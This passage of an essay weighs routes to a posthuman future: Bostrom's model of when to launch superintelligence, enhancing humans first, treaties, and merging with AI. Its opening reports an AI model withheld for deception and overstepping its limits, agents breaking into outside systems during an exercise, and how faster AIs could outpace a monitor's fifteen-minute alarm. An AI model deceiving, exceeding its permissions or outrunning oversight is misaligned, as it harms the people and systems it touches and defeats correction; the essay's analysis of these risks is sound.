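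This is good evidence for the first premise, at least in a mild form. OpenAI wanted a model that was honest and stayed within its limits, and had strong commercial reasons to produce one, but it didn't succeed. The episode also counts against the idea that engineers design the part of an agent that matters. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If the fault lay in a planning program that someone had written, OpenAI could presumably have edited the program instead.

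A model overstepping to finish its user's task is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want people dead, because the model is still doing something close to what its user asked.

The critics can also claim the case as a success. Marks had suggested that systems might start deceiving people before they were good at it, and here OpenAI caught a deceptive model before releasing it. The company lost a product launch but now has an example to study. If every failure on the way to superintelligence were like this one, learning from smaller failures might well work. But developers can only report the deception they notice. The planned repair could teach the next model to be honest or just to avoid the kinds of dishonesty that OpenAI's tests detect, and the test results might look the same either way.

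OpenAI did not catch every failure before it caused harm. During a cybersecurity exercise in the summer, hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged other incidents, including break-ins by its agents at a German coding forum and Australia's public health insurance system. People investigated and made changes, so developers could learn from these failures too, but finding out afterwards is too late for the kind of failure that Yudkowsky has in mind. OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

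One of its responses was new monitoring software designed to flag unusual behaviour by agents within fifteen minutes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. That is a short time for a system that works at about human speed, but one that thought 100 times faster would have 25 hours of thinking time before the alarm went off, and one that thought 1,000 times faster would have more than ten days. Developers could use equally fast AI systems as monitors, but then people would be relying on the monitors to be aligned.

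## The view that superintelligence is how living people become posthuman

Some people think superintelligence might well kill everyone and still want somebody to build it soon, because they expect to die without it. A woman who is sixty today can't benefit from embryo selection, and she would be too old to benefit if human researchers learned to reverse ageing in 2100. An aligned superintelligence might do the research on ageing, enhancement and uploading while she was alive to use it. On this view, superintelligence is the only route quick enough for people who already exist.

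The view needs research to go extraordinarily fast, and it needs the benefits to be worth a serious risk of extinction.

### A century of research in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI would cause a "technology explosion", a large and lasting increase in the rate of technological progress. They measure AI research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to do the same work. As of early 2025, running a model of a given ability was becoming about ten times more efficient each year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends multiply AI research effort by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

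Progress doesn't rise in proportion to research effort, because the easy discoveries are made first and people working in parallel get in each other's way. Taking both into account, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress at the recent rate. In their conservative case, training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI systems match human researchers, which their model converts into more than three hundred years of progress. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments need equipment and waiting time, but that is still far less than the growth in the conservative case.

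The margin is so wide that the exact figures hardly matter, but the conversion from effort to progress is a guess based on a simple growth model. Nobody has seen research effort grow nearly this fast.

A century of progress would also not necessarily make anyone posthuman. The century is an average across all fields, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say it could happen with no progress in medicine if mathematics, computer science and simulation moved fast enough. They think medical advances could drastically extend healthy life, but they list drug development among the fields that would speed up least. The woman of sixty therefore needs to know how much AI can shorten biological research in particular.

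Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a developer's version of the same hope in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to *Full speed ahead!* by Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician and critic of this vision, the essay's central idea is that a "country of geniuses in a data center" could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Häggström reports that Amodei's follow-up, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is mostly about what could go wrong, including misalignment, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs. Amodei had not withdrawn the promise, however. He thought the geniuses might arrive as early as late 2026, and on Häggström's reading he still insisted that developers had to push forward.

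### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how much risk the promise of superintelligence is worth. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better analogy than some critics' comparison to Russian roulette. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die without treatment, and the same goes for everyone now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

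His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average living person would have another 40 years, roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so the average person would live about another 1,400 years.

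If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than the 40 years they would otherwise have, as long as *x* is below 97%. When a reader took this to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable, Bostrom answered that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level.

The general condition for launching is:

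*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

- *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, here 1/40.
- *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- *q*₀ is how good a year of life is without superintelligence.
- *q*₁ is how good a year of life is after a successful launch.

The formula follows because someone with a constant yearly risk *m* of dying lives 1/*m* more years on average. Never launching is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀, launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁, and the condition holds when the second is larger.

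Suppose that superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because it cures many diseases but can't stop ageing. People then live for another 60 years instead of 40, and if those years are no better than before, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 97% to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If all 60 years were twice as good, the limit would be 67%. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should launch if the limit is 97% but not if it is 33%. The 97% figure therefore comes mostly from the assumption that superintelligence would abolish ageing for everyone.

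The limit also differs from person to person. With the same gain of 20 years, a person who has 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, while a child with 75 years left should accept at most 21%. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. He thinks that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it has a further reason to hurry.

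### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research cuts the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed fraction each year. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to this level:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *r* is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), which is almost the same as *g* when progress is slow. If the risk starts below that level, the best time to launch is now. The table shows the delays the formula gives.

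| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
| 5% | No delay | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour launching superintelligence early. Very fast progress soon makes the launch fairly safe, so there is little reason to wait longer. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the launch becomes hardly any safer. The longest delays make sense when progress is somewhere in between.

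Häggström is appalled that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in Bostrom's models, even with a 95% risk of killing everyone. In this model, that happens only if safety research is so ineffective that it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 people would otherwise expect. The arithmetic is correct, but many people will see the result as a reason to distrust the method.

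The less extreme cases are more troubling because they are more believable. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best choice in the model is to wait nine years and then launch, with a 32% chance that everyone dies. Waiting until the launch was nearly safe would take several more decades, and most of the people whose interests are included in the model would be dead by then.

Assuming that posthuman life is better has a limited effect on these results. Suppose that the risk starts at 80% and falls by 5% a year, and that people value each year of life 3% less for every year it lies in the future. If life after superintelligence is no better than life now, the best delay is 24 years. If it is twice as good, the best delay is 15 years, and if it is ten times as good, just under 10. Even if it is infinitely good, the best delay is more than eight years. Once posthuman life is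 far more valuable than ordinary life, the best delay depends mainly on the chance of reaching it. Making that life better still doesn't change the chance, so assuming it is a thousand times better rather than ten adds very little to the case for hurrying.

Most other adjustments to the model favor more caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, which suggests that they value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. When Bostrom includes this in the model, the best delays get longer, though not dramatically.

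A more serious flaw is that the model assumes a constant death rate, which has to be 2.5% a year to give people an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Real death rates are low for the young and climb with age, so a short delay causes far fewer deaths than the model assumes. With 0.8% in the formula, and safety improving by 5% a year, the risk at which it is best to launch drops from 32% to about 12%. The delay from a starting risk of 50% then grows from nine years to 27. The true figure lies somewhere in between, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. This makes delays of a decade or two look much more reasonable than Bostrom's results suggest, though it doesn't justify waiting forever.

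His argument also assumes that no other treatment is coming. He accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline was about to slow by 90%, even without AGI, it might be best to launch AGI in 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long. One reader complained that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, because his argument depends heavily on superintelligence being the only route quick enough, which is an assumption of the model.

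### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so Bostrom adds a model with two periods. The first lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before wide deployment. He expects safety research to speed up enormously at the start of the pause, because researchers will have the real system to study and can use its abilities in their work. This burst might last for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then very slow progress indefinitely.

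On these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts months or a few years. In several scenarios it is also best to reach AGI sooner than developers otherwise would, because a month of research is more useful with the real system than without it. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". One reader compared it to driving at a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

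The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, developers learn how dangerous their system is from repeated tests. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests Bostrom imagines can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

All of this assumes that AGI is fairly harmless until somebody launches it. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so during an exercise meant to find out what they could do. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch but expects his conclusions to hold anyway. If studying the system is dangerous, though, some of the risk comes before the pause has done any good, and hurrying towards that stage is less attractive. The burst of safety progress would also have to produce lessons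 that still hold for superintelligence, which Yudkowsky doubts.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In early 2026, he thought any lead was only a few months. Longer pauses need governments, and he lists many ways such pauses could go wrong. Work might move to secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Or a temporary ban might become permanent, and everyone now alive would die of ageing or another existing cause.

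### Counting only people who exist

The calculation assumes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist and gives no weight to bringing new people into existence. On this view, extinction is as bad as the deaths of about eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations doesn't make it worse.

In *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius (2009) gives the underlying principle as the slogan that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The principle is intuitively appealing. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, no existing person is worse off, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out. It would be odd to tell the couple they had wronged a child who doesn't exist.

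The principle looks worse when nobody has children. *Against person affecting views* (2009) imagines that everyone alive is sterile. Most people are unhappy about it, but they live out their lives, and then humanity ends. It concludes that the world as a whole matters, not just the particular people in it. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can count the last generation's unhappiness, but that seems a small part of what has gone wrong.

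People who deny that creating happy people is good often argue that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, so nobody gains. A second difficulty, which *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* points out, is that the same reasoning makes it no worse to create miserable people, since nobody loses either. Superintelligence might create enormous numbers of new minds, and if they all suffered, Bostrom's calculation would come out the same.

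Bostrom's model counts only people who already exist, which has one advantage for anyone worried about being replaced. *Repugnance and replacement* notes that many moral theories, including many person-affecting ones, would in principle allow someone to kill all humans and replace them with far happier beings. A view that counts only present people would not allow this. Bostrom's model can still recommend a terrible gamble with present people's lives, but only for their own sake.

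Bostrom is best known for the opposite approach. His 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* held that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, because so many future lives were at stake. Some supporters of faster AI reject that argument outright. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, for example, objects to giving extinction an extraordinary moral weight not given to other risks. Bostrom doesn't go that far. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for discussion, he wrote that other important factors also had to be considered, and that he might never get round to analysing them.

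Readers were not satisfied with this. Bostrom told one of them that he was not claiming the person-affecting view was correct, or even that he held it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more complicated ethics, like a party in a parliament, and that it was worth finding out how that party would vote. Another reader called the premise "deeply sociopathic" and said it would have led earlier generations to gamble the whole human future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a theoretical position. That is a reasonable defence of the paper but a weaker defence of the surgery comparison, which Bostrom calls "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is true only on the person-affecting view.

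Another reader tested how much the result changes if people care a little about the future, by supposing that they would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the earlier case, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%. They would still expect to live for almost 700 more years. A fairly small concern for posterity therefore halves the danger, which makes the original result look fragile.

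### What people want besides more years

The model also leaves out most of what existing people care about. A father may want his daughter to grow up more than he wants another thousand years for himself, and many people would hate the thought of humanity ending even if they would not live to see it. Bostrom discusses the first kind of concern. He agrees that love for children and grandchildren is a reason to wait, but people also love their parents and grandparents, who can't wait, and he guesses that the two roughly cancel out. They might cancel out if people wanted only more years for their families, but some parents also want their children to have children of their own, and Bostrom's calculation doesn't include that.

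It is hard to say how strongly people care about the distant future. One participant in the discussion argued that people care mainly about living relatives. He cited falling birth rates, how people handle their own money, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in a simple way. His opponent argued, in an exchange with Bostrom, that nearly any politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe. Both could be right, since people can be horrified by something and still spend very little to prevent it.

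Another reader said that people want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that most people already don't understand their devices or institutions, and that AI could help with better explanations and perhaps cognitive enhancement. Explanations would help up to a point. But if a world run by superintelligence were too complicated for an ordinary mind to follow, people would have to enhance their minds just to keep the understanding they already had. They would have a much less free choice than the people in Bostrom's earlier example, who were offered a pill if they wanted a longer life.

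Häggström, who is 58 and would like to reach 65, has a broader objection. He thinks an ordinary person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years, and would find the question absurd. If Bostrom's defenders reply that people are confused about what they really want, they are proposing to override those people's wishes for their own good, at the risk of killing them.

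Häggström is guessing about the answers, and people do seem to value extra life more when they actually face the question. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. He uses it to show that old people still want to live, but it doesn't show that they would gamble with their lives. A patient who won't give up more than a month for excellent health may be even less willing to risk all their remaining time on superintelligence.

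Häggström proposes informed consent as the remedy. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He also accuses Bostrom of encouraging people to rush while keeping a convenient excuse, since he can tell anyone who objects that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom had already conceded to a reader that people would probably quote the paper in this way, as they would much of his other work.

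Bostrom wrote that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis like his can inform the decision whoever makes it. He expected the real process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. He described fairly what such an analysis can do, but much of the force of the comparison with surgery comes from the patient choosing and taking the risk alone. With superintelligence, a few developers or governments would impose the risk on eight billion people at once, including people who had refused it and children too young to decide.

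### What a life expectancy leaves out

The model measures survival but not the other three conditions for leaving room for posthuman futures. It gives every survivor of the launch the same 1,400 years, which assumes that everyone has access to enhancement. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves this outside the scope of his paper. If only a tenth of the survivors received the treatment and the rest lived as long as they would have before, the average would be about 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%.

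An average life expectancy also doesn't show who dies and who benefits. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. One reader noticed that killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, would then score the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. The reader added that anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer the first option, because the survivors could have children, yet nearly everyone would call it monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies are sensible, and both rely on considerations that life expectancy doesn't measure.

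The model gives every year of life a positive value, so death is the worst possible outcome. Some readers were more afraid that a few powerful people would control a superintelligence and could keep everyone else alive in permanent servitude, which a long life would make worse. Bostrom argues in *Deep Utopia* that life after superintelligence could still be meaningful. But the formula would have to represent the possibility of a bad long life with a negative *q*₁, and then even a launch that killed nobody could be a mistake.

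The model also does not require anyone's mind to change. People could live all 1,400 years with the intellect and temperament they have now. Greater changes could affect the result only through *q*₁, which rises if enhanced people enjoy life more. Its value would be the same whether or not they had chosen the change, and whether or not they were still the same people afterward.

People would also have to make these choices quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a century of progress in a decade to an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect AI advisers to help, but human brains and institutions would still limit how fast people could decide. If a superintelligence dosed everyone through the water supply without asking, people would have no decision to make, and the outcome would count as a complete success in Bostrom's model.

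## The view that people should be enhanced first

People who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build soon can still hope for a posthuman future if people are enhanced first. They would delay superintelligence, use the time to make people much more intelligent, and leave those people to build a safe superintelligence or find a way to do without one. Vinge favoured amplifying human intelligence in 1993 partly because he thought it would be easier than building AI. Supporters of this approach now expect it to take much longer than building AI, but favour it because they think it would be safer.

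### Researchers a step beyond Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is probably solvable, but not by people only as clever as today's researchers. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online companion to their book, they point out that scientists often cling to a wrong theory until experiments force them to drop it. This is usually harmless, but it would be fatal if the experiment were the first superintelligence. They want researchers who could tell, before anyone tries an idea, whether it works or only sounds good.

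Their evidence that people can do this is Einstein, who worked out general relativity by thinking hard about a small amount of evidence, long before anyone put clocks in orbit. Someone a step or two beyond Einstein might catch their own rationalisations and expect a plan to work only when it would. But Einstein also spent about thirty years on a unified field theory that didn't work, so he couldn't reliably tell when he had found the right answer. Enhancing people first will work as planned only if greater intelligence also improves that ability.

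Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be safer to have enhanced people solve alignment than to ask AI systems to do it. They argue that an AI system clever enough to succeed would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Humans, in their view, come "pre-aligned", with the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else. The enhanced researchers would need to be clever enough to design a superintelligence whose goals they understood, but they would not have to become superintelligent themselves.

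Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether enhancing researchers would work, and they want humanity to try other approaches as well. They also insist that AI companies must shut down first, because enhanced researchers might need decades to solve alignment and could not win a race against an industry that might finish in six years. Enhancement would come too late to save anyone if the decisive advance in AI arrived in 2028 or 2032.

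A shutdown would also need something to follow it. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a ban would eventually fail, because researchers would find cheaper ways to build AI or somebody would cheat. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level of competence forever would take draconian control over what people think and do. They wouldn't want to keep humanity at that level anyway, because they believe its descendants "deserve to become whatever they wish to be".

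### Pearce's explosion in living brains

The philosopher David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes a more ambitious version, in which people go through the intelligence explosion themselves. He doesn't expect designer babies to cause it, since gains passed from one generation to the next would take hundreds or even thousands of years to add up. He expects it to come from adults who edit their own genes, with the help of software that is good at particular tasks:

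1. A person uses software to predict what a set of genetic changes would do to their brain.
2. They make the changes and become better at genetics and programming.
3. They use these abilities, and better software, to plan a larger set of changes.

Pearce applies Good's argument to people instead of machines. He thinks easy-to-use gene-editing tools would let many people take part without understanding the genome in detail.

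One of Pearce's own examples shows why the process might be slow. Scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then adds a gene variant that dulls pain, which might have side effects of its own. He accepts that proper trials would take decades and expects enthusiasts to go ahead without them, probably with some personal tragedies. But skipping the trials doesn't remove the delay, because people would still have to wait to see what each change had done before they could sensibly plan the next.

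### Why start with children

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI alignment before turning to human enhancement, makes the case for starting with children in his 2026 *FAQ*. He asks whether AGI will arrive too soon for reprogenetics, the choosing or editing of future children's genomes, to help. Children take 15 to 20 years to grow up, so enhancing adults sounds quicker. He would prefer that if anyone had a method, but he expects finding one to take decades, for several reasons:

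- Nobody knows how to make an adult much cleverer. Billions of living people provide evidence about genes and intelligence, whereas a researcher who treats one volunteer and waits a year has one data point.
- Each experiment could take months or years. Animals are no substitute, because nobody has a good measure of animal intelligence that carries over to humans.
- Adult brains have lost much of their flexibility. A developing brain can adjust to a genetic change in ways that an adult brain can't.
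- The skull, the immune system and the barrier between blood and brain all make it harder to deliver drugs, cells or electrodes.
- Treatments for adult brains have a small market. Reprogenetics can use the same methods as work on preventing inherited disease, and many parents already use IVF.

Reprogenetics would start with data on which gene variants are associated with higher intelligence. Scientists would grow eggs or sperm from stem cells, then select or edit the DNA until an embryo had many of those variants. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main work left is in stem cell biology, and that researchers can test most of it in animals.

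Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, another of Benson-Tilsen's essays, one reader guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make large increases in intelligence technically possible within five to ten years, while another guesses about fifty years. A critic of the plan allows 15 to 30 years to develop the technology and at least 20 more for the children to grow up. The first adults with greatly increased intelligence might therefore be at work in 25 years or in more than 50, and they would still have to solve alignment.

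The genetic evidence may also be weakest for the large increases in intelligence that the plan needs most. A reader of the *FAQ* objected that many small genetic effects might not add up when scientists combine them, and that side effects would take decades to measure. Another participant expected safety to limit the increase, because too large a brain or too high a metabolism would cause health problems. Data from living people can show how to make a child as clever as some people already are, but they are much less informative about going beyond Einstein, because hardly anyone has been that clever.

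### What ten years are worth

Benson-Tilsen concedes that if AGI comes within 15 years, reprogenetics is "almost totally useless". He still recommends working on it, partly because so few people do, and he would rather be the third person speeding up human enhancement than the three-thousandth working on AI safety.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks nobody should be very confident that AGI will come that soon. He argues that AI systems got most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out, so their rapid improvement is weak evidence that they can think of new things. A reader replied that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving a task, can teach it skills that its trainers didn't have. This weakens Benson-Tilsen's argument, but it doesn't show when AGI will come.

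He uses a short calculation to show that the work is worthwhile even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose that *h* is the chance of AGI arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already. Suppose also that AGI would kill everyone, but that enhanced people would be able to prevent this once they were ready. Being ready in year 40 instead of year 50 then helps only if AGI would have arrived between those dates, so it reduces the risk of extinction by:

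(1 − *h*)<sup>40</sup> − (1 − *h*)<sup>50</sup>

Benson-Tilsen works this out for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. The table adds 2% for comparison.

| Yearly chance of AGI | AGI arrives before year 40 | Reduction in risk from being ready ten years sooner | AGI has not arrived by year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 8 points | 36% |
| 5% | 87% | 5 points | 8% |
| 10% | 98.5% | 1 point | 0.5% |

Reducing the risk of extinction by even one percentage point would be worth a great deal of money. But if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, it still arrives before the enhanced people are ready in 87% of cases, even if the work finishes ten years sooner. The calculation is a good reason for some people to work on reprogenetics, but it doesn't show that reprogenetics is likely to save anyone. If enhanced people had only an even chance of success, the five-point gain would fall to two and a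 half points.

Slowing AI down changes the result far more. Suppose a ban prevents AGI for thirty years, after which the yearly chance is 10%. The chance of reaching year 40 without AGI rises from 1.5% to 35%, and being ready in year 40 rather than year 50 reduces the risk by 23 percentage points, compared with one point without the ban. Benson-Tilsen accordingly calls a pause the top priority in *New cause area*, an earlier essay from 2026, but adds that people would still need a way out of the pause.

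### How long a slowdown would last

Some proposals to slow AI would provide very little of the time this plan needs. Dario Amodei, who called for a slower pace in September 2026, spoke of an "extra year or two". Two years might be enough for better safety tests, or for the kind of brief pause Bostrom prefers, but a child conceived at the start would be only about fifteen months old at the end. In Benson-Tilsen's model, if the yearly chance of AGI is 10%, two years without that risk would raise the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI only from 1.5% to 1.8%.

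Other people want governments to ban superintelligence. Andrea Miotti argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer an example of such a treaty in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would have unlimited duration and ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a similar draft, published in November 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount, beginning with GPT-4. MIRI's version would start with the United States and China and is meant to buy "breathing room", partly for research into how to design superhuman minds safely.

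A treaty with no end date might not last forever, because both drafts let a country leave with twelve months' notice. A country that left could not easily start building superintelligence, because it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips. Other countries could also still use force to stop it, though it might be willing to fight them.

Two nuclear treaties that Yudkowsky and Soares mention give some idea of how well a ban on superintelligence might hold. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles for an unlimited period, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Thirty-two years would be long enough for the most optimistic version of reprogenetics, but would leave the enhanced researchers only a few years to work on alignment. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has lasted since 1970, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North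 Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single superintelligence could be enough to kill everyone, so a ban would have to last as long as the second treaty has and work much better.

Ending the ban for a good reason might also be difficult. The draft forbids superintelligence "by any means", and any country can block a change to its main text. If enhanced researchers announced in 2070 that they had solved alignment, one government could keep it illegal for them to use the solution. That government might be right to do so if no unenhanced person could check the researchers' work.

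### Smarter people might build AI sooner

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) warned that enhancement would bring machine superintelligence closer, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it would probably be better to enhance people first, so that more competent people could oversee the change. He did not think enhancement would let people keep up with machines, since even a greatly enhanced brain would be far below the limits of what computers could do.

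Benson-Tilsen makes the objection more specific in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects every reason he can think of why enhancement might backfire. He doesn't believe many of them as stated, though some worry him. One is that clever people would speed up theoretical research the most, because it depends on difficult ideas. Inspectors can find large training runs, but theoretical research is harder to detect because it needs little more than ordinary computers. Clever people might help alignment less, because alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments to run and can't divide up the work as easily. A ban could therefore hold for thirty years and then become impossible to enforce just as the first enhanced children grew up.

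He answers in general terms in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), by asking whether people would be safer from AI if everyone were less intelligent. Few would say yes, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so higher intelligence would probably reduce the risk. In the later essay he points out that this argument has a weakness, because laws and institutions have adapted to the people who exist now and a sudden change could disrupt them. If so, the present level might be the safest for a while without any coincidence.

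He also replies that people would have less reason to gamble on AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing. He adds that the heads of AI projects would find it harder to ignore the danger if they were clever enough to see it clearly.

That last reply doesn't fit the present very well. A reader pointed out that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are working on the risks of AI, and concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with good judgement about strategy. Some of those people may have thought about the risks and disagreed, but the example makes it harder to assume that wisdom comes with IQ. Benson-Tilsen compares the danger to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. IQ is much easier to measure than wisdom, so parents who chose an embryo for its intelligence would mostly be choosing for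 IQ.

### Whether enhanced people would be aligned

One critic thinks that enhancing people would replace a hard alignment problem with a harder one. Society would come to depend on enhanced people's decisions, just as it might come to depend on AI, and people already have selfish drives, carry out coups and become corrupt when they gain power. Developers can also control an AI model by copying it, pausing it, returning it to an earlier state, examining its internal workings and retraining it, none of which anyone can do to a person. Trying to would usually be monstrous. An experiment to find which genes make people kinder would take about twenty years.

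The critic also doubts that human values depend on having a human brain. People learn most of their morality from their culture, much of it through language, and language models can learn from the same material. Values have also changed a great deal over history, so even future humans might not keep ours.

These points do show that Yudkowsky and Soares's term "pre-aligned" is too strong. The main reply is that enhanced people would start much closer to the rest of us than AI does, so they might need much less correction. Better tools also don't guarantee that developers can make AI safe. In 2026, OpenAI had nearly all the tools on the critic's list and still could not get GPT-6.1 Astra to stay reliably within its limits. Language models also may not act on what they have read about morality.

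Enhanced people would also be easier to stop than a superintelligence. They could not copy themselves, they would need about twenty years to raise another generation, and they would think at roughly human speed. The critic agrees that the delay would help, because society would have one or two decades to prepare after the first enhanced children were born. This is reassuring if enhancement is modest, but much less so in Pearce's version, in which people keep enhancing themselves.

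### An enhanced elite

Even kind and sensible geniuses might form a class that everyone else had to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab by enhanced researchers. They would want to start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly, and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives.

But an embryo has no record of altruism, so these safeguards suit the enhancement of adults, which Benson-Tilsen expects to be slower. He wants reprogenetics to be available to everyone. He thinks restricting it to good people would be unethical and probably impossible, and that wide access would help the majority keep a dangerous minority in check. Wide access could still be combined with selection for character if many parents used reprogenetics and an institution later chose its researchers from the adults who had shown good character.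 The first group might still be small and close-knit, and Benson-Tilsen worries that its members would make the same mistakes and that society would trust them too much.

Wide access would also depend on cost. A reader of the *FAQ* feared that if enhancement was expensive, some couples would decide not to have children because they couldn't afford to make them competitive. The answer was that the research is expensive but the methods could become cheap. Genetic predictions would also have to work well for people of every ancestry, and Benson-Tilsen wants to fund research to help make them do so.

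Another reader thought that reprogenetics would repeat the history of eugenics, with its inflated promises and its appeal to prejudice. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes the two because under eugenics an authority judges which traits are good for everyone, whereas he wants parents to choose for their own children. He proposes legal protection for that choice, rules against pressuring parents, and outside auditors to enforce the rules. These measures would protect parents from the state, but they would do less to protect them from social pressure, since parents might feel they had to enhance their children because everyone else was doing it.

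The children could not choose to be enhanced, although no child chooses its genes now. Reprogenetics avoids the worry that people might not survive their own enhancement as the same person, because it doesn't alter an existing mind. For the same reason, it does not directly help people already born. They could become posthuman only if the enhanced generation grew up and found a treatment for them in time.

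## The view that people can merge with AI as it improves

Some futurists and technology executives think living adults could also become posthuman by joining their minds to AI systems so closely that they share in the systems' gains. It would then matter much less whether people or machines improved faster, because people would be part of the machines.

Merging with AI leaves room for people only if the human part of the combination keeps doing something that matters and the person who merges is still the same person afterward.

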